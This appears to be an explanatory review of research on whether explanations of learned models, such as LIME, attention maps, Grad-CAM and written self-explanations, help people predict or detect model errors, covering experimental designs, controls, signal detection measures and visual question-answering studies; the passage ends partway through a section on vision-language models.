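# Explanations as a Guide to Model Failure: How People Foresee the Errors of Learned Systems, and When a Person and a Model Together Beat Both

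## What does it mean to foresee a model's error, and why might an explanation help?

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the answers of learned models understandable to the people who use them. A learned model is a computer system that maps inputs to outputs in a way fitted to data, rather than by hand-written rules. Some learned models do classification, which means giving each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "fracture" or "no fracture" for an X-ray. Others do question answering, which means returning an answer to a question that sometimes comes with a picture or a document. An explanation is any extra output that is supposed to show why a model gave its answer. All learned models make mistakes, and one long-standing hope is that people who see explanations will learn when not to believe the model.

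Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same ten photographs with an explanation of each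 prediction, which highlighted the parts of the image that had counted most towards it, and asked again. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

A student who understands that the classifier relies on snow can predict an error before the classifier answers. Given a new photograph of a husky in a snowfield, she will expect the classifier to get it wrong.

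However, the study measured only trust and guesses about the mechanism, and did not ask anyone to make such a forecast. It also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and nearly half the students had thought of snow without help. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test with 200 people, planting misleading cues such as a text tag or a blurred background in the training data. When participants had no warning that such a cue might exist, none of the three kinds of explanation helped them detect it. With a warning, one kind helped, but only for cues that were easy to see. The husky students had seen two revealing mistakes and had some training in what to suspect, which may be much of the reason the explanations worked.

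### Kinds of explanation

The method behind the husky pictures is LIME, a form of feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The scores appear as a heat map or saliency map on an image and as highlighted words in a text. If a model diagnoses a patient with flu, the scores might appear as a short list in which sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

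To get its scores, LIME cuts the picture into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records how the model's output changes for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily and allowing only a handful of patches into the sum. The sum approximates how the model behaves on pictures close to the original, but may be quite wrong about the model elsewhere.

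Another approach is to show similar past cases, such as the closest one that the model gave the same label or the closest one that it gave a different label. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) compared this approach with feature attribution on hospital data that included chest X-rays. On their own, the similar cases carried more information relevant to the medical decision than the feature attributions did, but both carried far less than the patient data they came from.

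A system can also display its confidence, the probability that the model attaches to its answer. When Ribeiro and colleagues gave Google's Inception network a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar, its top answers were "electric guitar" at 0.32, "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. A top score of only 0.32 suggests that the answer may be wrong. Researchers disagree on whether displayed confidence counts as an explanation. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) tests it alongside heat maps as another way to let people see into a model, while *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) treats it as a baseline that a proper explanation ought to beat. The second view expects more of an explanation, since a confidence score takes almost no work to show.

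Finally, explanations can be written reasons. Language models now write these for their own answers, and researchers call them self-explanations. Two papers from early 2026, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), find that self-explanations make a model's further answers easier to predict. However, being able to predict a model's answers is not the same as knowing when they are wrong.

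### The truth, the model and the gap between them

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 studies that tested explanations on people, and found that every quantitative measure in them concerned one of three functions of an input x.

- f(x) is the true label.
- g(x) is the label the model gives.
- z(x) is the model's error: 1 where f(x) and g(x) differ, and 0 where they agree.

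In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the edge of the region where z(x) = 1 the model's error boundary. They warn against confusing it with the decision boundary, where the model's output switches from one label to another. In the husky case, f depends on the animal and g on the snow, so z is 1 for huskies in snow and for wolves without snow.

The students could work that out because they already knew f. Anyone who can tell a husky from a wolf only needs to learn g and compare the two to find the error. But people often consult a model because they don't know f. Adebayo and colleagues mention a model for detecting hip fractures that turned out to rely on which scanner had taken the image. Someone who learns this can often guess the model's output, but she can't say which patients it got wrong unless she knows who has a fracture. Chen and colleagues prove more generally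 that explanations cannot improve people's understanding of z unless people bring some intuition of their own about the task.

A person can therefore face several different tests, which are easy to confuse. Chandrasekaran and colleagues worked with a visual question-answering model, which takes a photograph and a question about it. The model had learned some unreliable shortcuts. For example, when asked the colour of a banana, it often answered "yellow" regardless of the picture. Suppose the photograph shows a green banana.

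| Task | What the person sees | What the person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failure prediction | photograph and question | whether the model will get it right |
| Simulation | photograph and question | what the model will answer ("yellow") |
| Error detection | photograph, question and the answer "yellow" | whether that answer is wrong |

Here error detection takes only eyesight. Someone who had never heard of the model could do it, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues hid the model's answer from the people they tested. The other two tasks, failure prediction and simulation, require different knowledge of the model. A person who knows that the model had no mechanism for counting can expect it to fail on a photograph of nine sheep without knowing which number it will give. In the hip-fracture case, a person can simulate the model but can't predict whether it will fail.

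### The claim and its argument

The claim at issue is that explanations are valuable mainly because they help people foresee failure. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, included a similar idea in the explainable AI programme it started funding in 2017. Its slides for prospective contractors list what a user of an explainable system should be able to say, including "I know when you fail" and "I know when to trust you". *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), on parole decisions, still expects explanations to improve performance because decision-makers will recognise when to trust the AI and when to ignore it.

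The argument for the claim starts from what Bansal and colleagues call AI-advised decision making, in which a person, such as a doctor, gets a model's recommendation and then makes the decision.

1. The person has the last word. On each case she accepts the model's answer or overrides it.
2. Where she accepts, her decision is the model's decision, right or wrong. Any difference between her accuracy and the model's must come from the overrides.
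3. Overriding a right answer loses a case. Overriding a wrong one may win a case.
4. So she does better than the model only if her overrides fall largely where z(x) = 1, and for that she needs some idea of where that is.
5. An explanation can therefore lift her decisions above the model's only if it helps to show her where the model is wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much hangs on step 4. Take a model that is right on 80 cases out of 100, with two possible answers to each. A person who overrides ten cases at random will on average throw away eight right answers and correct two wrong ones, which leaves 74. If eight of the ten are real errors, the total is 86. (*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) takes up the formal conditions for a gain over both partners.)

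I would be too quick to treat the argument as airtight.

In step 3, overriding a wrong answer only "may" lead to the right one because it depends on how many answers are possible. With two possible labels, knowing that the model is wrong is enough to identify the right answer. But the question-answering model of Chandrasekaran and colleagues chose among a thousand answers, so a person could be sure that "yellow" was wrong and still not know the right answer.

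By the same argument, a rise in a person's accuracy is weak evidence of foresight unless she and the model together are more accurate than the model alone. If she is much less accurate than the model, an explanation can improve her decisions just by leading her to accept more of the model's answers, right or wrong. Fok and Weld suspect this happened in a group of studies in which explanations seemed to help. In those studies, the model was much more accurate than the people, and people with explanations never became more accurate than the model.

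Guo and colleagues accept the premise that an explanation is worth however much it improves a decision. They prove that an explanation computed from the input and the model's prediction cannot improve the best expected score of an ideal reasoner who sees both and knows how they relate to the truth. The explanation gives such a reasoner no new information. Any benefit to real people must therefore come from helping them with their limits. For example, highlighting a patch on an X-ray may help a tired radiologist who had overlooked it.

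Fok and Weld take the argument furthest, claiming that an explanation helps a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that how faithfully it describes the model's workings is largely irrelevant. In their example, a model predicts that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the person must either solve the maze herself or trust the answer. If the model draws the path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. A valid path confirms the answer, but an invalid one does not prove that the maze has no solution. This kind of explanation can help her detect an error on this maze, but it need not help her foresee which mazes the model will get wrong.

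### Other reasons to want an explanation

Many people who want explanations are not deciding whether to override a model. Fok and Weld restrict their argument to decision making for this reason. The other purposes give more reason to doubt the word "mainly" in the claim than to doubt the steps of the argument.

Someone refused a loan by a bank wants grounds to contest the decision, or to know what to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start from this person's point of view. They propose telling the applicant, for example, that she was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. This describes g near the applicant's case but leaves open f, whether she would have repaid the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), in *Automated credit assessment*, took a similar line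 after an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough.

Lawyers and regulators want accountability. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues argue that an explanation should let an observer determine how much a particular input influenced the output, such as whether race affected a criminal sentence or why two similar applicants got different answers. They also observe that society generally demands an explanation only when there is some reason to think a decision went wrong.

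Developers want to repair the model, which takes much of the same knowledge as foreseeing its errors. Someone who knows that the model relies on snow can also collect pictures of huskies in snow. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, partly by using words like "Posting" in the message headers. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning looked at explanations and removed words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which took under eleven minutes of work along each chain of workers, the retrained classifiers did much better on real websites. The evidence on diagnosis is less encouraging. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found that the 54 people in its study recognised defective models mostly from the predictions, even when they also saw feature attributions.

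Finally, some scientists want to use a model to learn things about the world that they don't already know. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program trained to a superhuman level by playing against itself, and gave four of the world's top grandmasters example positions to study. All four then did better than their baseline on positions that called for those concepts. They were learning about chess, so they didn't need to know where AlphaZero goes wrong.

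## How do experiments measure whether people can foresee errors?

Early work on explanations had no agreed way to test them, and many researchers trusted that they would know a good explanation when they saw one. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed three levels of test. In the most demanding, people do a real job with the system's help, such as diagnosing patients. In the second, people without special training do a simplified version of the job. The least demanding test has no participants. Instead, the researcher computes a score, such as how few features an explanation uses, as a stand-in for how well people would understand it. The paper left open how to tell whether results from a less demanding test carry over to a more demanding one.

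### What participants see and what researchers score

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could predict a model's failures. Each online worker got one question, such as "Is it raining?", and 100 photographs, and guessed for each photograph whether the model would answer correctly. On the first 50, some workers learned after each guess whether the model had been right. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, and the score was the share of those guesses that were correct. Some workers also saw a heat map, or a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers that left out the answers themselves. Always guessing that the model would be right would have scored 58%, which serves as the baseline.

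In error detection, the participant sees the model's answer and judges whether it is wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that when a task has only two labels, this amounts to asking for her own decision. Longer outputs need different scoring. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a test in which candidates check a mixture of true and unsupported statements. The test scores both the errors they correct and the true statements they wrongly change, because counting only the corrected errors would reward people who distrust everything.

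In forward simulation, a guess counts as right if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. In a test of explanations for a bird classifier, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) separately scores whether participants picked the model's answer and whether they picked the true species. A keen birdwatcher could score well on the true species and still fail to predict any of the model's mistakes. To exclude such prior knowledge, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used artificial line graphs that a simulated AI sorted into "Class A" and "Class B". The 200 participants could rely only on the highlighted parts of the graphs and what they had learned from 20 training examples with feedback.

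Counterfactual simulation tests whether people know how a model's output depends on its input. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, participants say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the test easier to run by editing the input and asking participants what the model would now output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the task in the same way. One of Hase and Bansal's film reviews read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the model had labelled it positive. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and made some smaller changes. LIME's explanation of the original attributed the positive label mostly to "funny" and "moment", which the edit kept, so a reader could infer that the label would stay positive. Five of six answers were right with explanations from LIME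 or from a method that shows a similar past review, compared with three of six without explanations. Hase and Bansal chose this item to illustrate a success, and results were worse on many others.

Finally, participants can do the task themselves with the model's answer in view. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, had 1,058 people guess ages from photographs of faces. They recorded how far each guess was from the true age and from the model's guess, and used the second distance as a measure of trust. This design is the closest to ordinary use, but a better score may only mean that people copied the model more often.

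### Controls

The most basic control is a group that gets everything except the explanation. In Chu and colleagues' study, people guessing ages alone were off by 10.0 years on average, people who saw the model's guess by 8.4, and people who also saw a heat map by 8.0. The heat map added no statistically significant benefit, but without the middle group, it might have seemed responsible for the whole two-year improvement.

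Hase and Bansal tested the same people before and after they saw explanations. In the forward task, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output on up to 32 new inputs. They then reviewed the 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The difference between the two scores is the simulatability gain, which some papers report in a normalised form. Hong and Roth also used a before-and-after design to test self-explanations, with both people and language models making the predictions. Hase and Bansal credit any gain to the explanations, but people might improve just from seeing the examples twice, as in the husky study. This probably mattered little here, since average scores on the forward task fell slightly with three of the five kinds of explanation.

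A false explanation is a stricter control because it tests whether the explanation's content matters. Chu and colleagues gave some participants random heat maps that highlighted the background, and others heat maps from a second model that had learned to use the background as a clue to age. Both groups saw the same guesses from the good model. Average errors were 8.7 years with the random maps and 8.5 with the misleading ones, and neither differed significantly from the 8.0 with genuine maps. Participants still rated the random maps 4.7 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.4 for the genuine ones.

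Baer and colleagues varied how accurate the explanations were. The highlighted region overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part of the graph that determined the AI's answer. People predicted the AI's answers less accurately at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, so in this study the content of the explanations did matter. But even with perfect explanations, only some participants did much better than chance.

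Researchers also have to test people on inputs they haven't studied, or a good score may just reflect memory. In their forward task, Hase and Bansal showed no explanations for the test inputs, partly because LIME displays a predicted probability that nearly gives away the model's answer. But this design can miss some of the help that explanations give in ordinary use, where people read the explanation of the case they are judging. It might help with that case without teaching them anything that applies to other cases.

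The sample also needs enough model errors. If a model is right 95% of the time, a participant who knows the subject can score about 95% on simulation by always giving the true answer, without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, also recommend adding model errors, after finding that language models standing in for human participants mostly solved the task themselves and made little use of the explanations.

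The last problem is leakage, where an explanation gives away the model's answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the question is about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might suffer, and the options are "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted, so anyone can pick "exhaustion" without reading the question. The researchers measured leakage by checking whether a language model could guess the answer from the explanation alone. By this test, about 85% of human-written explanations leaked on common-sense questions, and about 97% on a task about how two sentences relate logically.

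Since good explanations usually leak, discarding the leaky ones would leave very little to study. Hase and colleagues instead calculate the simulatability gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then average the two with equal weight. This adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the common-sense questions, the simulator predicted 92% of answers with one model's explanations and 90% with human explanations. After the adjustment, the gain was 14.7 percentage points for the human explanations and −1.3 for the model's, which is within the margin of error of zero.

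Leakage is especially damaging in failure prediction, because a participant who can read the model's answer off the explanation is really doing error detection.

### Hit rates, false alarms and sensitivity

Reporting only accuracy can be misleading, even in a well-controlled experiment. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and a participant flags the cases where she expects it to be wrong. She flags 12 of the 20 errors and 16 of the 80 correct answers. She has judged 12 + 64 = 76 cases correctly, fewer than the 80 she would have got by flagging nothing.

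| Measure | Calculation | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (12 + 64) / 100 | 76% | How often is she right about the model? |
| Hit rate | 12 / 20 | 60% | What share of the errors does she catch? |
| False alarm rate | 16 / 80 | 20% | What share of the correct answers does she doubt? |
| Precision | 12 / 28 | 43% | When she flags an answer, how likely is it to be wrong? |
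| Sensitivity (d′) | z(0.60) − z(0.20) | about 1.1 | How well can she tell errors from correct answers? |

Her flags do help identify errors. The model is wrong on 43% of the cases she flags and on only 11% of the rest. If a hospital could get a second opinion on only 28 cases, choosing the ones she flagged would catch 12 errors, while choosing at random would catch between five and six on average. However, if there are two possible labels and she overrides the model on every case she flags, she corrects 12 answers and spoils 16. With two labels, overriding every flagged answer improves accuracy only when the precision of her flags is above 50%.

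The sensitivity index d′ comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgements based on noisy evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it for people who check AI outputs. The theory assumes that each case gives the person some degree of doubt, which is stronger on average when the model is wrong, and that she flags the case if her doubt passes a threshold. In the simplest version, doubt follows a normal curve for errors and another of the same width for correct answers, and d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. If she flags 60% of errors and 20% of correct answers, d′ is z(0.60) − z(0.20), which is 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09. Someone who couldn't tell errors from correct answers would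 have a d′ of 0.

Her accuracy is poor because her threshold, which is separate from her sensitivity, leads her to flag answers too readily. If she kept the same d′ but flagged only her strongest doubts, she could catch about 24% of the errors while doubting only 3.5% of the correct answers. Her accuracy would then be about 82%, higher than the 80% she would get by never flagging anything.

The same calculation shows that filling a test with model errors can make her flags look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. If half the cases were errors and her hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, her accuracy would be 70%, well above the 50% for never flagging, and her precision would be 75%. Her ability would be much easier to see, but far fewer than 75% of her flags would be right in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. She might also change her threshold for flagging if she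 knew that half the answers were wrong.

Small samples can also make d′ infinite, as when a participant sees three errors and catches them all, for a hit rate of 100%. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which gives a hit rate of 3.5 / 4, or 88%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends this correction and advises estimating sensitivity over several test items.

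An explanation can shift a person's threshold for saying yes without making her better at telling when yes is correct. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of them with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A hit meant finding a theme that was present, not catching an AI error. Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who got a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation.

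*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection to final decisions. It counts a hit when someone whose own answer was wrong accepts correct advice. In its model, a person who is poor at telling good advice from bad can still do well by accepting nearly all the advice of an AI that is more accurate than she is.

### Simulation, preferences and real decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from simulation carry over to decisions. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food, and was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people saw each plate with its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the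 AI's decision. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendation and its explanations.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Simulation: participants who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
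| Decisions: participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

In the simulation task, performance did not differ between the two kinds of explanation, but people making real decisions caught many more errors with the similar plates. If each override counts as a flag, these averages give a d′ of about 1.1 for the similar plates and 0.8 for the ingredient list. The people making decisions still preferred and trusted the ingredient list, even though it left them worse at catching errors. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that people predicted a model better when they rated its explanation higher.

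The case against simulation is somewhat weaker than the case against preferences. Overall accuracy on the real decisions did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation either, so the simulation result was misleading only about the cases where the AI was wrong. The simulation task was also odd, because participants knew the true fat content and could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right. They scored 64%. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results.

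They suspect the difference comes from effort. People have to study the explanation to simulate the AI, but when making a decision they can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a third study, 11 people thought aloud while making the decisions, and eight preferred the similar plates, as most people in the simulation experiment had. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

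If that is right, success at failure prediction or simulation shows what people can work out when the task requires them to look, but only a decision experiment can show whether they use that knowledge. People who fail at prediction or simulation may still catch errors when making decisions. In one of the decision examples, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A participant who saw fries among the "similar" plates could catch that mistake even if she could not have predicted it.

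## Do explanations help people predict when a visual question-answering model will fail?

In 2017, Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran what they believed was the first test of whether explanations let people predict a model's behaviour. They reported in a preprint that year, and again in a 2018 paper with more variations, that people predicted the model much better after watching it handle 50 photographs, but that explanations made no measurable difference.

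### The model and its quirks

The researchers nicknamed their model Vicki. To answer a question, it assigned a probability to each of 1,000 possible answers. It was competitive with the best models of its time, scoring 62.2% on a standard test where people scored 83.3%.

Many of the model's mistakes followed patterns, so someone who noticed the patterns could predict many of its failures. It often settled on an answer after only half the question. It tended to answer "2" to "How many" questions and "white" to "What color" questions. It also had no way to reject a question that made no sense. When the researchers asked about the colour of the grass in photographs without any grass, it gave the main colour of the scene, such as blue. When they asked what a sign said, it sometimes named the most prominent object, such as a banana.

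Most people start out too optimistic. In a preliminary study, 88 people who had never seen the model at work predicted whether it would answer 1,000 questions correctly. They expected a correct answer about 75% of the time, but the model was right on only about 62% of the questions. They often expected it to do well on counting questions, which were one of its weaknesses.

### What people learned from feedback

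In the main experiment, 280 online workers each saw a single question with 50 training photographs, with or without feedback, and then with 50 test photographs without feedback. Keeping to one question made patterns in the model's answers easier to notice. The seven questions used were about the number of people in the picture, their activity, the type of room, the species of an animal, the colour of an umbrella, the time of day and whether it was raining. Some workers predicted whether the model would be right, while others predicted its exact answer from a menu of all 1,000 possible answers. For the second task, the researchers paired questions with random photographs, most of them probably unrelated to the question, because such pairs bring out the model's quirks.

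| | Predicting success or failure | Predicting the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 58.29% (always guess "correct") | 31.43% (always guess the model's usual answer to that question) |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Feedback added 13.09 percentage points on the first task and 29.84 on the second. Workers learned, for example, that the model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the weather, and that it gave the time as "daytime" rather than a clock time. One worker guessed that it picked the brightest colour in the picture.

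The preprint also tried training people on groups of 4 to 16 photographs to which the model had given the same answer. This made the shared answer easier to guess during training, but these workers scored only 41.6% on single photographs in the test. (Feedback is one of several ways to learn a model's limits, and it works without any access to the model's internals.)

### Three kinds of explanation

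Other workers also saw one of three displays.

The first was a bar chart of the model's five highest probabilities, without the answers they belonged to. One tall bar and four short ones suggest that the model is probably right, while five bars of similar height suggest that it may be wrong.

The second was a pair of attention maps. The model weights each region of the photograph and each word of the question, and those with higher weights influence its answer more. The maps coloured the regions and words by weight.

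The third was a heat map from Grad-CAM, a method that also works on networks without such built-in weights. An image-processing network detects many visual features and records where each one occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM calculates how much a small change in each feature would change the score of the chosen answer. It then combines the features' locations into a heat map, giving more weight to the more influential features.

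Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested these displays in three arrangements: throughout training and testing, with feedback; in training only, with feedback; and in testing only, without feedback. None produced a statistically significant difference on either task. In the preprint, people who saw explanations were slightly worse at predicting the exact answer.

### What the displays left out

The researchers also trained simple programs to predict the model's failures, which gives some idea of how much useful information each display contained.

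| What the program used | Accuracy at predicting success or failure |
|---|---|
| The highest probability | 60% |
| The five highest probabilities | 61.43% |
| The question and the photograph | 65% |
| The question and the Grad-CAM map | 73.14% |
| All 1,000 probabilities | 81% |

The programs learned from about 81,000 examples and the workers from 50, so the researchers warn against comparing their abilities. The table still helps explain why the bar chart failed. Even with all that training, a program given the chart's five numbers reached only 61.43%, while workers with feedback already reached about 76% without the chart.

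The network with all 1,000 probabilities did much better, probably because its input showed which answers the model was choosing between. It could learn, for instance, that "2" is often a default guess. The bar chart left out the answers so that workers couldn't simply check them, but this may also have removed most of the information about failure that the probabilities contained.

The program that used the Grad-CAM maps reached 73.14%, so the maps may have contained clues to failure that the workers missed. This is uncertain because the researchers don't report how well a program would do with the question alone.

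A footnote to the preprint suggests showing people the output of the 81% predictor as an explanation. People would learn from it when to expect an error, but nothing about how the model works.

### How strong is the null result?

The groups were small. In the preprint, two people did each combination of question and condition, so each group had 14 people and made 700 test predictions. If those predictions were independent, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 4.5 percentage points, and differences between workers would widen it. The study could therefore have missed a gain of four or five points, though probably not one as large as the 13-point gain from feedback. The 280 workers in the 2018 paper were spread across two tasks and all the arrangements, so its groups can't have been much larger on average.

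The paper also supports its conclusion by noting that the groups' 95% confidence intervals overlap. Such intervals can overlap a little even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant, but the overlap here was large, so this objection probably doesn't matter much.

The narrow choice of questions may matter more. A worker who gets feedback on the same question for 50 photographs can quickly learn how the model tends to answer, so an explanation has less to add. But the explanations didn't help workers without feedback either.

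There is little evidence that experts would have got more out of the displays. On a short version of the failure task, without feedback, a researcher who worked on visual question answering scored 80%, and a computer vision researcher from another area scored 60%. But this compares only two people, and they differed in familiarity with such models rather than skill at reading explanations. The study's own researchers found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations when they tried the tasks, which counts against the idea that experts would read them better.

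Finally, the model was weak by later standards. The result might not carry over to models that make fewer and less regular mistakes.

### Follow-up studies

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) seems to contradict the Vicki study from the same year. People judged whether a model had answered a question correctly, without seeing its answer. They were right 57.5% of the time without an explanation and 70.0% with a written reason and a heat map. On a similar task about recognising activities, their accuracy rose from 51.5% to 80.5%.

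But this was closer to error detection than to failure prediction, because participants saw the correct answer and the written justifications often revealed the model's answer. In one example, the model wrongly labelled an activity as vacuuming and wrote a justification for that label. Anyone who reads the justification next to the correct label can tell that the model was wrong.

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues came closer to repeating the Vicki test in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020). They asked 90 people, in six groups of 15, to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and collected 10,513 predictions. One group saw no explanations. The others saw attention maps, outlines of important objects, written descriptions or some combination of these. Every group that saw explanations predicted more accurately overall than the group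 that saw none. The improvement was statistically significant when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061).

This is the best evidence against the null result, but it has weaknesses. The chi-squared test behind these figures assumes that every prediction is independent, but the 15 people without explanations made 4,124 predictions, about 275 each. Some explanations also used labels and descriptions that people had written for the photographs, which gave participants information that the model didn't have.

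The participants were also poor judges of which explanations to rely on. When the model was right, they predicted better with explanations they had rated as helpful, but when it was wrong, they predicted worse with them. One group, which could redraw the attention map and see how the model's answer changed, was more confident than the other groups but less accurate.

A companion study, *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020), asked people to rank four types of question by how well a model handled them. Each group had ten people. Everyone saw the model's top five answers with their probabilities, and half the groups also saw attention maps. For an older model, the correlation between people's rankings and the true order was 0.757 without the maps and 0.805 with them, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.07). For a newer model,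 the correlation rose from 0.611 to 0.921 with the maps.

The second gain is large partly because the group without maps scored low. Knowing that a model is worse at counting than at recognising actions is useful, but it doesn't help people predict which counting questions the model will get wrong.

### Why attention maps mislead people

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, found a likely reason why attention maps don't help. People expect a model to be right when the map highlights the part of the picture that matters. One of the Vicki workers had already complained that this rule doesn't work. Ray and colleagues tested it by comparing the maps with records of where people had looked when answering the same questions. The average correlation was almost the same when the model was right (0.32) as when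 it was wrong (0.31).

In one example, the model answered "pickup" when asked "What kind of truck is this?" about a dump truck. The attention map highlighted the truck. The model had used the right part of the picture but still misidentified the truck, so no one could have predicted the error from the map.

The researchers therefore added error maps. They trained a second network to predict whether the model would fail, and it was right about 70% of the time. They used Grad-CAM to highlight the parts of the picture that pushed this second network towards predicting failure. In the truck example, the error map highlights the truck too, which suggests the model may have trouble with it.

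They tested two versions, each combining the error map with a new attention map. The first used the part of the model's attention that differed most between right and wrong answers. The second used a map trained to resemble where people look.

| What people saw | All cases | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
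| Error map and selected attention map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Error map and human-like attention map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

The abstract reports an improvement of "an expected 30%", but overall accuracy rose by only about three percentage points. With the first version, people caught 11 percentage points more of the failures but also doubted more of the correct answers. They still became better at telling the two apart, as d′ rose from about 0.34 to 0.51. The second version gave a similar d′ of 0.52. With 2,250 to 3,960 predictions per group, a three-point gain is a little more than chance would usually produce, assuming the predictions are independent.

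These results support the Vicki study on ordinary attention maps and are based on far more predictions per group. They conflict with the gains that Alipour, Schulze and colleagues reported. Alipour was also one of Ray's co-authors, and their 2021 paper lists the earlier study among those in which attention maps had not been very helpful.

The error maps did help, but they are a failure predictor's output shown as a picture. The predictor was right about 70% of the time and people who saw its maps about 60%, so much of its information seems not to have reached them. Ray and colleagues came close to pointing out that the maps just show a predictor's output when they devised a fake explanation, which highlighted the centre of the picture if the predictor expected success and random areas if it expected failure. On their automatic measure of helpfulness it scored 14.51, while none of the genuine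 maps scored above 5 on its own. They didn't test it on people, but a display like this could warn of failure very well while explaining nothing about how the model works.

### Newer vision-language models

Vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, have since replaced models like Vicki. They can explain their answers in writing, and most recent studies test these written explanations instead of heat maps.

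In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), people saw a question, a model's answer and its written explanation, but not the image. Blind users are often in this position. In one example, a model answered "noon" to a question about the time of day, citing a clock and the shadows in the photograph. The right answer was "afternoon", but the explanation sounded convincing to anyone who couldn't see the photograph.

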